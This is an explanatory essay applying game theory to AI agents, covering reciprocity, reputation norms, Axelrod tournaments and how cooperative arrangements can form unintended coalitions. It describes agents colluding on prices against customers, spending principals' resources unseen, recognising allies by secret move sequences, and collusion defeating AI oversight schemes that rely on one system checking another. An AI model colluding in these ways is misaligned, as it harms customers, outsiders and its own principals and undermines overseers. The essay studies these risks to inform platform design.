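# Reciprocity, reputation, group selection and enforcement among AI agents, and the unintended coalitions they can produce

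## Why AI agents need reasons to cooperate, and when their cooperation is unwanted

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents that work for different principals may buy from one another, share resources and negotiate. Often each agent can do better for its principal by not cooperating, although all of them would do better if they all cooperated than if none did. Economists and biologists call this a social dilemma. They have studied for decades how self-interested parties come to cooperate anyway, whether by repaying past treatment, by acting on reputation, through competition between groups, or under rules that somebody enforces. Researchers now apply the same ideas to AI agents. But an arrangement that makes agents cooperate can also lead some of them to help one another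 at the expense of outsiders or of the people they are supposed to serve.

### Three social dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times running in early 1950. The story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry recounts. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for agents that run on large language models, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

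| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more. Yet two defectors get 1 each, where two cooperators would have had 2.

The donation game separates the two effects of a cooperative act. A player may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b larger than c; a player who refuses pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the row player earns:

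| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| **Refuse** | b = 3 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma in the first table is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff.

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Three players each hold one unit and may put it in a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players share it equally, including anyone who put in nothing. Each contribution therefore returns half a unit to every player, and one player's earnings depend on how many of the others contribute:

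| | Neither contributes | One contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Keep the unit** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A player always earns half a unit more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. A player who keeps it while others contribute is a free rider. In laboratory games, people tend to contribute at first and then stop as free riding spreads. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* article reports that cooperation became stable once experimenters let players pay to punish the previous round's free riders.

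### What self-interest and selection predict

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Each of the three games has exactly one Nash equilibrium when played once, and in it nobody cooperates. This can happen even if no player is malicious and all of them understand that they would do better if everyone cooperated.

Giving AI agents almost the right goals may not be enough to produce a good outcome. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) constructs a case where the result is still terrible. Two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two choices. People want that quality to be high. Each agent's score is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level or 2 if the levels are equal. If both choose 7,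 each scores 9, but either can score 10 by dropping to 6. If both choose 6, each scores 8, but either can score 9 by dropping to 5. The undercutting continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium. A bonus of 4 is not small on a scale of 7, but a finer scale can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to the public's without changing the outcome.

Replicator dynamics gives a similar result without assuming that anyone reasons. It models a population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common, whether through offspring, imitation or sales. Suppose N agents meet at random to play the donation game, and i of them always help while the rest always refuse. A helper has i − 1 other helpers among its N − 1 possible partners, so it earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average. A refuser has i helpers among its possible partners and gives up nothing, so it earns bi/(N − 1).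 The biologist Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that refusers earn more at every value of i, so helpers die out and the population's average payoff, (b − c)i/N, falls with them. In a population of 20 with ten helpers, b = 3 and c = 1, a helper earns 0.42 and a refuser 1.58. The average payoff falls from 2 when everyone helps to 1 when half do and 0 when no one does.

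Current language-model agents behave much as this theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with reasoning on or off. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated. Such results are limited evidence about agents at work, because the games are famous enough to appear in training data, different framing can change a model's choices, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The LessWrong essay *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* raises all three objections. But the incentive to defect does not depend on how any one model plays a laboratory game.

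Developers can prompt or train their agents to be generous, which may help. But Tewolde objects that the operator of an open platform cannot count on every provider doing so, or on agents staying generous under strong pressure to earn more. This is why researchers are interested in arrangements that make cooperation in even a selfish agent's interest.

### Four mechanisms

In direct reciprocity, an agent decides whether to help another based on how that agent has treated it. In reputation-based cooperation, which biologists call indirect reciprocity, it decides based on what it knows about how the other agent has treated third parties. Group selection spreads a trait because groups with more of it grow faster than other groups, outcompete them or get copied more. Institutional enforcement upholds cooperation through a shared rule and a body or procedure that applies it, for example through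 fines, binding contracts or decisions that agents delegate to a mediator.

Direct reciprocity, reputation and group selection are three of Nowak's five mechanisms of cooperation. The other two are kin selection, in which organisms help genetic relatives, and network reciprocity, in which cooperators survive by clustering among fixed neighbours. Both have some bearing on AI agents, especially kin selection, since agents can share an origin much as relatives share genes.

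Enforcement comes from the study of punishment and institutions, and Nowak deliberately left punishment off his list. Every evolutionary model of punishment at the time relied on another mechanism, such as reputation or group selection, and punishment only raised the level of cooperation which that mechanism made possible. The objection has force because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so an agent may contribute but leave the punishing to others, which makes it a second-order free rider. *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas* nevertheless counts punishment and reward among the additions to the original five mechanisms. Enforcement arguably also meets Nowak's own definition. *Human cooperation*, his 2013 review with David Rand, defines a mechanism as a structure of interaction that can make selection favour cooperation. A platform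 operator who builds fines or binding contracts into the software through which agents meet changes that structure, without needing any agent to volunteer as a punisher.

### How AI agents differ from organisms and people

Anyone with an AI agent's files can copy it exactly. Agents are therefore unlike the organisms evolutionary theorists had in mind, which reproduce slowly, or the people game theorists had in mind, no two of whom are identical. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may run copies or near-copies of one program to act for them. An agent that faces its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma can reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate even in a single round. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating because the agent's choice is evidence about its copy's choice, while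 causal decision theory favours defecting because neither choice causes the other.

Agents may also be able to read each other's code. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a game for them, and each program cooperates only if the other is identical to it. Both programs then cooperate, and neither person can gain by submitting a different one. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this equilibrium fragile because the programs must match exactly. It also excludes any agent that isn't a copy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) makes the looser and more realistic assumption that agents learn only how similar they are, for instance that both came from the same code base.

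Agents that are not copies may still share a maker. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that a small number of similar models will likely power many agents, because leading models cost so much to train. A maker's name can then serve as a tag, a visible mark that agents use to decide whom to help. Biologists describe similar cooperation with "green beard" models, named after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and disposes them to help anyone else who has one.

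Selection also works differently among AI agents. Developers retrain agents, and users switch to agents that serve them better. When a user switches, one agent in effect dies and another is born. Hammond and colleagues treat both retraining and switching as selection pressures, and note that neither faces the speed limits of natural selection.

An animal that helps a stranger bears the loss itself, but an AI agent that helps another agent uses its principal's money, time or data, and the principal may never find out. Social norms, laws and evolved dispositions keep such problems in check in human societies, but the counterparts for AI agents are mostly not yet in place.

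### When cooperation is unwanted

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation at the expense of a third party. In the standard example, sellers' pricing programs keep prices high and buyers pay more. The developers need not have intended this, because a program that learns from profits may learn to collude. Collusion is also a concern in AI safety, because some methods for supervising AI rely on one system to check or argue against another and may fail if the two cooperate.

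An unintended coalition is a set of agents that cooperate with one another at a cost to outsiders or principals, in a way the designers did not want. To identify one, an investigator has to establish three things:

- **Who is inside.** The boundary may follow a tag, a shared history, a good reputation or membership of an institution.
- **Who bears the cost.** It may fall on excluded agents and their principals, on a third party such as a customer, or on the members' own principals.
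- **What keeps members loyal.** A member can often gain by taking help and giving none, so a lasting coalition needs something that makes this unprofitable. Any of the four mechanisms might provide it.

Collusion overlaps only partly with this definition. Two agents can collude once and never meet again, and a coalition can do damage just by withholding help.

Teamwork among agents is welcome when it benefits the group without harming anyone else. A company that runs five agents to write and test its software, for example, wants them to favour one another's requests. Coordination can look like favouritism even when it has no victim. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with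 2 of 40 without that specialised training. Agents like these would do well among their own kind and badly with others, but they share a goal, and an outsider who adopts the local convention gets its full benefit. A coalition based on tags would still refuse an outsider who behaved exactly as its members do. The LessWrong essay lists impartiality as a property that evaluators should measure, by checking whether an agent cooperates better with some counterparties than others on grounds irrelevant to cooperation, such as which company made them.

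### Twenty agents from two makers

Suppose twenty agents use a trading platform, twelve from maker A and eight from maker B. Each round, the platform pairs them at random, and each agent can see who made its partner. An agent can help its partner by giving up 1 point, and the partner then gains 3. If every agent helps, each gives up 1 point and receives 3, for a net gain of 2 per round.

Now let each agent help only agents from its own maker. An A agent has 19 possible partners, 11 of them from A. It earns 2 when it meets one of those and nothing when it meets a B agent. A B agent has only 7 possible partners from its own maker. The averages per round are:

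- A agents: (11/19) × 2 = 22/19 ≈ 1.16
- B agents: (7/19) × 2 = 14/19 ≈ 0.74
- All twenty: (12 × 22/19 + 8 × 14/19) / 20 = 376/380 ≈ 0.99

Just over half of the possible gain has gone, because 96 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed. The same method gives the result if only the A agents discriminate while B agents go on helping everyone:

| Who helps whom | A agent | B agent | Average of all twenty |
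|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All help all | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each helps only its own maker's agents | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| A agents help only A agents; B agents help all | 2.42 | 0.11 | 1.49 |

The two-sided favouritism leaves everyone better off than on a platform where nobody helps, but worse off than on one where all agents help each other, which is presumably what the designers wanted. Compared with universal help, A agents lose 0.84 a round and B agents lose 1.26. B agents are no less generous to their own side than A agents are, and they lose more only because there are fewer of them. If only A agents discriminate, they do better than under universal help and B agents do worse.

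A user with a B agent is worse off for having chosen the smaller maker, and so has a reason to switch to A. If one user switches, A has thirteen agents and B has seven. The averages under two-sided favouritism then become 1.26 for A agents and 0.63 for B agents, which gives the next user a stronger reason to switch.

The tag identifies which agents are on the same side, but none of this explains why an A agent would help another A agent. An A agent that accepted help from other A agents but never gave any would earn (11/19) × 3 ≈ 1.74 a round instead of 1.16. So in a single round, neither helping only agents from the same maker nor helping everybody is a Nash equilibrium.

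## What theory says about reciprocity

In a single round, an agent does best by accepting help and giving none. If it will meet the same partner again, the partner can refuse to help next time. The biologist Robert Trivers introduced this idea, direct reciprocity, in 1971, and theorists have since worked out how much cooperation it can sustain. Their results apply equally to cooperation that harms outsiders.

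### How likely another meeting has to be

Suppose two agents play the donation game, and after every round there is a chance w that they will play another. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. An agent that plays tit-for-tat helps in the first round and afterwards copies what its partner did in the round before. Two such agents always help each other, and each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) on average. A constant defector that meets a tit-for-tat player gets b in the first round and nothing from then on. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better with each other than the defector does with them if

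(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

An agent that defects only once faces the same condition. It saves c now and loses b in the next round if there is one, which has probability w. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating is better only if w exceeds 1/3. If w is 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average. Against a tit-for-tat partner, another tit-for-tat player then earns an average of 20, while a constant defector earns 3.

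The condition does not explain how cooperation starts. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses 1 point to each new partner. But if a share p of its partners also play tit-for-tat and w = 0.9, it earns 20p − (1 − p) per partner, compared with 3p for a defector, so it does better once p exceeds 1/18, or about 6%. A small cluster of agents that repay one another can therefore spread in a population that otherwise never cooperates.

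### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that moved at random. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It also won the second tournament, which had 63 entries, many from people who knew the first result.

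Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as its partner cooperates, and is simple enough for others to understand. It also does not try to outscore its partner. It won on total points by getting good results with many different partners.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which tries to escape cycles of retaliation, won 31%. The field suited both, since the entries cooperated in 75% of moves on average. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament with 272 strategies, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries but came only 16th. Most of the top places went to programs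 that researchers had trained by machine, which cooperated with each other while apparently exploiting weaker opponents. Tit-for-tat is a good rule in a population that already tends to reciprocate, but the tournaments do not show that it is the best rule everywhere.

### What mistakes do

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. Real agents do, or they misread what a partner did. The table shows what happens when the first of two players defects by mistake in round 2 (C is cooperate, D is defect, and the first player's move comes first):

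| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another mistake, which may leave both of them defecting. In the long run, the four combinations of moves become equally common, however rare mistakes are (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*). In the donation game, each player's average payoff then falls from b − c to half of that. In the rerun of Axelrod's tournament, a 1% chance of error reduced cooperation from 75% to 65% and knocked tit-for-tat out of first place.

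Generous tit-for-tat sometimes helps a partner that has just defected. If it forgives a defection with probability q, a constant defector gets qb a round in a very long game, while a cooperator gets b − c. The cooperator does better only if q is below 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. A player that forgives almost that often ends most chains of retaliation at the first opportunity.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if its partner helped and changes it if its partner did not. As the table shows, two players that use it recover from a mistake after only one round of mutual defection. A 1993 paper in *Nature* by Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the strategy widely known. Of the sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round, *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) identifies only three that cooperate fully with copies of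 themselves when mistakes are rare. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three that stops helping immediately after a partner defects.

Win-stay, lose-shift has a weakness: it helps a constant defector every second round. The defector averages b/2, so win-stay, lose-shift can resist defectors only if b − c > b/2, or b > 2c. Imhof and colleagues proved that win-stay, lose-shift also takes over a large population of constant defectors, constant cooperators and tit-for-tat players under this same condition. Without the tit-for-tat players, b has to exceed 3c. Tit-for-tat displaces the defectors but never becomes dominant itself, partly because constant cooperators can spread unopposed among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then exploit them.

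Those results assume that new strategies appear very rarely. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations in which they appear far more often. With 1,000 players and a new random strategy in about one update in a hundred, cooperation prevailed nearly all the time, even when the helper lost 95% as much as the recipient gained. Populations of 100 mostly failed to sustain cooperation. Cooperation usually broke down because reciprocators drifted toward being too lenient, and a variety of strategies slowed that drift. If this carries over to AI agents, a platform where nearly all agents run on one or two models might lose cooperation more easily than a diverse one. However, Nowak's players follow far simpler rules than a language model does.

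### What the folk theorem allows

According to the folk theorem, repeating a game can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure if the others turned against it, provided the game goes on long enough and the players care enough about the future. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means each player must get more than the payoff from mutual defection. If one player departs from the pattern, the others punish it, for instance by defecting for ever. A patient player would lose more from the punishment than it could gain by departing.

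Many of these patterns are unfair. Suppose one agent helps in every round and its partner helps in every second round. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first agent's payoff averages 0.5 a round and its partner's averages 2.5. Both do better than the zero they would get from mutual defection, and with w = 0.9 neither can gain by breaking the arrangement. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem identifies arrangements that can last, but it doesn't predict which of them a group of agents will reach.

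### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player, an extortioner, can impose an unequal split on another. Suppose a player gains 3 points when it is helped and loses 1 when it helps. An extortioner could help with probability 0.6 after its partner has helped, and never after its partner has defected. Over a long game it then helps 0.6 times as often as its partner does. If the partner always helps, the partner earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 a round and the extortioner earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the partner helps half as often, both amounts halve, so the extortioner still gets three times as much. The partner's best response is therefore to help every time. Extortion strategies belong to a larger class, called zero-determinant strategies, each of which fixes a linear relation between the two players' scores.

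Extortion works only against a partner that gives in. Two of these extortioners would each help 0.6 times as often as the other, which drives both rates of helping to zero. The same happens when an extortioner meets a tit-for-tat player. As extortioners spread through a population, they therefore meet each other more often and earn less. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) covered a reply to Press and Dyson, which showed that a selfish strategy of this type fails over time in an evolving population. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, their ranks varied widely, and a generous one came first.

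Extortion can still succeed in very small populations, according to *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012), and it does well when two separate populations play each other and the extortioners' side adapts more slowly. A large company that uses a fixed program to negotiate with many customers' adaptable agents would resemble the second case. Customers' agents might protect themselves with strategies like CAPRI, which Murase and Baek (2020) found by exhaustive search in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. CAPRI cooperates fully with copies of itself and never lets an opponent end up ahead.

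### A cartel at the customers' expense

Whether reciprocity lasts depends only on the players' own payoffs. If a customer loses 5 points each time one agent helps another, the condition for reciprocity to last is still w > c/b, even though each act of help now does more harm than good overall.

A price cartel works the same way. Suppose n equal sellers offer identical products and together earn a profit of M per period by charging a high price. Each gets M/n. A seller that cuts its price slightly can take the whole market and earn almost M, but the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for ever, so nobody earns anything afterwards. Let d be the weight a seller gives to profit one period later, compared with profit now. Keeping to the high price is worth M/n × 1/(1 − d), so no seller gains by cutting if

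M/n × 1/(1 − d) ≥ M, which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers can keep the price high if d is at least 1/2, three if it is at least 2/3, and ten if it is at least 9/10. Customers pay the higher price but have no move in the game.

Rivals have to notice a price cut before they can punish it. If they take two periods instead of one, the seller that cuts its price earns M twice, and the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Software that checks rivals' prices every day or every minute lowers the threshold. A seller that gives next year's profit a weight of 0.9 gives tomorrow's profit a weight of about 0.9997, which would in theory let more than 3,000 sellers hold a high price. No cartel of that size is plausible, so something other than impatience probably limits real cartels. The sellers also have to settle on a price and tell a rival's cut from an ordinary fall in demand.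 They may not need to talk, since pricing algorithms have learned to collude in simulations.

### How cliques arise

On the trading platform with twenty agents, helping costs 1 and is worth 3, so c/b is about 0.33. Suppose that each further round happens with probability 0.9, and that the platform pairs agents at random. Let m be the chance that two agents which have just met will ever meet again. If there is another round, an agent has a 1/19 chance of drawing the same partner. Otherwise it is back where it started, with the same chance m. So

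m = 0.9 × (1/19 + 18/19 × m), which gives m = 0.9/2.8 ≈ 0.32.

Here m takes the place of w, because tit-for-tat players respond only to what their current partner did to them. At 0.32, m is slightly too low for tit-for-tat to do better than constant defection. Two tit-for-tat players each earn an average of 2/(1 − 0.32) ≈ 2.94 from the other, while a constant defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat player.

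Now let four agents deal only with one another. Each has three possible partners, so

m = 0.9 × (1/3 + 2/3 × m), which gives m = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Each member now earns an average of 2/0.25 = 8 from every other member by cooperating, and could get only 3 by defecting. The clique can sustain help that the whole population cannot. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Agents in the closed group | Chance of meeting a given partner again | Can tit-for-tat sustain help? |
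|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 18 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.32 | No |

With these numbers, the population of twenty is very close to the threshold. If the probability of each further round were 0.91 instead of 0.9, all twenty could sustain help. But the chance of meeting again always falls as a group grows, so for any w below 1 there is a size beyond which reciprocity alone fails.

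The members of the clique only need to be able to choose their partners; they don't have to be hostile to outsiders or care who made them. A clique doesn't necessarily harm anyone. If the other sixteen agents form four cliques of their own, all twenty earn 2 points a round. Agents lose out if they arrive later or find no group to join. A member that already has a willing partner in every round gains nothing by admitting a newcomer and risks losing 1 point.

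Agents that cannot choose their partners may still be able to recognise them. For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments, organisers held new ones in which entrants could submit several programs. A team from Southampton University entered 60 of the 233 programs in 2004, according to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020). *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains that each of the team's programs opened with a secret sequence of moves, which let them identify one another without any other communication. They then cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else. The ordinary programs also let a designated leader exploit them, which raised the leader's score and lowered their own. A program from the team won the noisy tournaments in both 2004 and 2005.

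This team's members had no interests of their own and gave up points because their designers had programmed them to, not out of reciprocity. But the case shows that agents can form an in-group through their moves alone, on a platform that hides who made them.

### How designers can respond to cliques

A platform can stop agents from keeping to a small group by assigning partners at random, but it would have to do so almost all the time. If two agents meet in a share k of rounds, their chance of meeting again is 0.9k/(0.1 + 0.9k), which exceeds 1/3 only if k is above 1/18. Members of a clique of four therefore need to play only a little over a sixth of their rounds with one another. Randomising half of all pairings would leave the clique intact. Randomising all of them would end it, but its members would also stop helping each other, and their earnings would fall from 2 points a round to zero.

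Longer relationships avoid that problem. If each further round happens with probability 0.95, any two of the twenty agents have a 0.5 chance of meeting again, and reciprocity can cover the whole platform. This requires agents to keep the same identity for longer, and updated agents to inherit their predecessors' records of past dealings. But sellers who expect to face each other for longer can also sustain a cartel more easily.

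Designers can also have agents trust newcomers at first, as tit-for-tat does. If w is 0.9, an agent with no other partner gains 20 points on average from a newcomer that reciprocates and loses 1 to a newcomer that defects, so it should help even if only one newcomer in twenty reciprocates. Clique members have no such incentive, so a platform would have to require them to help newcomers or pay them for it.

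Initial trust also attracts agents that defect and come back under a new name. Each time an agent does this, it saves 1 point and avoids retaliation. The platform can deter this by charging for each new name. With w at 0.9, the agent needs another name with probability 0.9, so a charge above 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 points makes the practice unprofitable. Honest newcomers must pay the charge too.

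## What theory says about reputation

On the trading platform with twenty agents, the chance that two agents will meet again is slightly too low for direct reciprocity to sustain help. Reputation removes the need for a second meeting, because other agents can learn that an agent refused to help and withhold their own help from it. This allows cooperation in larger populations, but it depends heavily on who knows what about whom.

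### Image scoring

The standard model comes from *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). In its simplest version, an agent has a good reputation if it helped the last time it had the chance and a bad one if it refused. Conditional helpers know a given partner's reputation with probability q, and they help unless they know it is bad.

Suppose everyone else is a conditional helper and the game is long. An agent that always helps gets b and pays c each round. An agent that never helps gets b only from partners that do not know its record, a share 1 − q of the total. Helping is therefore better if

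b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

If giving help loses the giver c = 1 and gains the recipient b = 3, reputation can sustain cooperation only when agents know more than a third of their partners' records. The game also has to last long enough for a bad reputation to matter. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, where each player either gives or receives in a given round, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where q is the fraction of records agents know. The average must therefore exceed two rounds if agents know every record and five if they know half.

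As a population grows, it becomes harder for its members to know enough of each other's records. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations in which about ten randomly chosen players saw each interaction, and help was worth ten times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Even when everyone knew everyone's record, cooperation rose and fell in cycles, because unconditional helpers spread among conditional ones and allowed defectors to return. The same happens among tit-for-tat players.

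Image scoring has another flaw, which better information cannot fix. An agent that refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, just as if it had refused a good partner. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that with public records, a good reputation is worth one extra benefit b. This is because an agent equally likely to give or receive will receive once, on average, before it next gives and its reputation is updated. Refusing a defector therefore saves c but loses b. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent does better to help everyone, and once enough agents do that, defecting becomes advantageous.

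Mistakes make this worse. If an agent fails to help by accident, its next partner may refuse to help it and get a bad reputation too, which may lead later partners to do the same. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, calculate that even a small rate of recording errors leaves half of a population of conditional helpers with bad reputations.

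### Judging an act by its recipient

Observers can avoid this problem by taking into account who was on the receiving end. A social norm, in this literature, combines a rule for acting on reputations with a rule for assigning them. A systematic search through 4,096 candidates turned up eight that sustain cooperation despite occasional mistakes, which Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) named in the title of *The leading eight*. The table compares image scoring with the two simplest of them:

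| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

All eight norms let a good agent refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation, and let a bad agent regain a good reputation by helping a good one. They differ mainly in how they judge help given to bad recipients. Six of them also consider the helper's own previous reputation, which requires still more information. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) proposes a simpler fix in which observers use image scoring but leave an agent's reputation unchanged whenever its partner was bad.

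If everyone shares the same records and mistakes are rare, the leading eight are stable whenever b > c. Glynatsi and colleagues also give the exact condition for simple standing and stern judging when mistakes are common:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)]

Here m is the chance that an agent is assigned the wrong reputation, e the chance that an attempt to help fails, and d the chance that a refusal is mistaken for help. If all three are 0.1, b/c has to exceed only 1.54. In simulations reported in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), populations that began by always defecting could reach the strategies of each of the eight norms.

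### When observers disagree

The leading eight depend, in effect, on a central authority that watches everyone and gives each agent a single public reputation. Without it, observers can disagree. Suppose a well-regarded agent helps a recipient that one observer correctly believes is good and another wrongly believes is bad. Under simple standing, both observers approve of the helper. Under stern judging, the mistaken observer also judges the helper bad, so the observers now disagree about two agents instead of one.

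Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, analysed how eight norms perform when everyone sees every act but judges it privately, with occasional errors. Under four of the norms, including simple standing, agents approve when a good agent helps a bad one. These norms keep cooperation close to its maximum if errors are rare, but they are so lenient that unconditional helpers can invade once b/c exceeds about 2. That would include the trading platform, where b/c is 3. Two stricter norms reach about 80% cooperation and resist unconditional helpers better. Under the last two, including stern judging, agents help each other half the time or less. Agents using stern judging cannot distinguish its followers from constant defectors, so defectors always invade.

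Earlier simulations had given similar results. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) found that most of the leading eight stop being stable when agents misperceive one another's actions. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores can restore stability, because a single misjudgement then matters less.

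### How reputation divides a population

Disagreement can also split a population into groups. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, each group keeps its own shared set of records. Everyone uses the same norm and ignores which group a partner belongs to. Suppose half of all meetings take place within groups and 1% of the entries in each set of records are wrong. Agents then help their own group 99% of the time under both simple standing and stern judging, but they help other groups about 97% of the time under simple standing and only 50% under stern judging.

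The reason is that under stern judging, an observer approves of an act only if its record of the recipient matches the one the helper acted on. Each error creates a mismatch between two groups' records, and each mismatch leads to others, until outsiders' reputations are effectively random. Agents can therefore favour their own group without any bias in their rules. Stern judging can even spread at the expense of simple standing, the gentler norm. Where b is only twice c, groups that use stern judging earn more.

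Agents may not keep individual records on outsiders. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, Masuda (2012) assumes that agents know the personal reputations of their own group's members but judge all members of another group by one shared reputation. Insiders may also judge a member's treatment of outsiders by a different standard from its treatment of insiders. Masuda checked 65,536 combinations of rules for acting and judging. The 588 that gave agents a positive payoff and were stable against a single deviant all required br > c, where r is the share of meetings within groups. One agent hardly affects the reputation of a large group, so only its fellow members can give it a reason to behave well.

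Where agents fully cooperate within their groups, Masuda found three stable outcomes:

| Outcome | Help for outsiders | Average payoff | If b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Always | b − c | 2 |
| Partial favouritism | Half the time | (b − c)(1 + r)/2 | 1.5 |
| Complete favouritism | Never | (b − c)r | 1 |

Complete favouritism needs a double standard in which insiders condemn a member for refusing to cooperate with another insider, but not for refusing to cooperate with an outsider in good standing. If agents have to judge all dealings by the same norm, only full cooperation is stable. The model does not show how a population would reach any of these outcomes.

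Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated one way that favouritism might develop. They divided 100 agents into five equal populations, each with a fixed trait. Every agent had a reputation score between −5 and 5 and a level of prejudice between 0 and 1. An agent's in-group was the agents with the same trait and level of prejudice. Each agent discounted outsiders' scores in proportion to its own prejudice, so a fully prejudiced agent treated every outsider's score as zero. After every 5,000 donation games, some agents copied the strategies of others, favouring those that had earned more, with a small chance of random change.

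No agent was prejudiced at the start, but within 10,000 generations prejudice had spread, and agents mostly dealt with and copied members of their own groups. Prejudiced agents gave up nothing to help outsiders and kept a good reputation among insiders, who provided most of their help. Unprejudiced agents then did worse because they helped outsiders that gave nothing back.

Cooperation increased along with prejudice. Agents could reach about 70% overall cooperation with average prejudice below 0.1 if they dealt almost entirely with outsiders, or with prejudice of 0.6 to 0.7 if they dealt mostly with insiders. A high rate of cooperation is therefore poor evidence that a population treats outsiders fairly.

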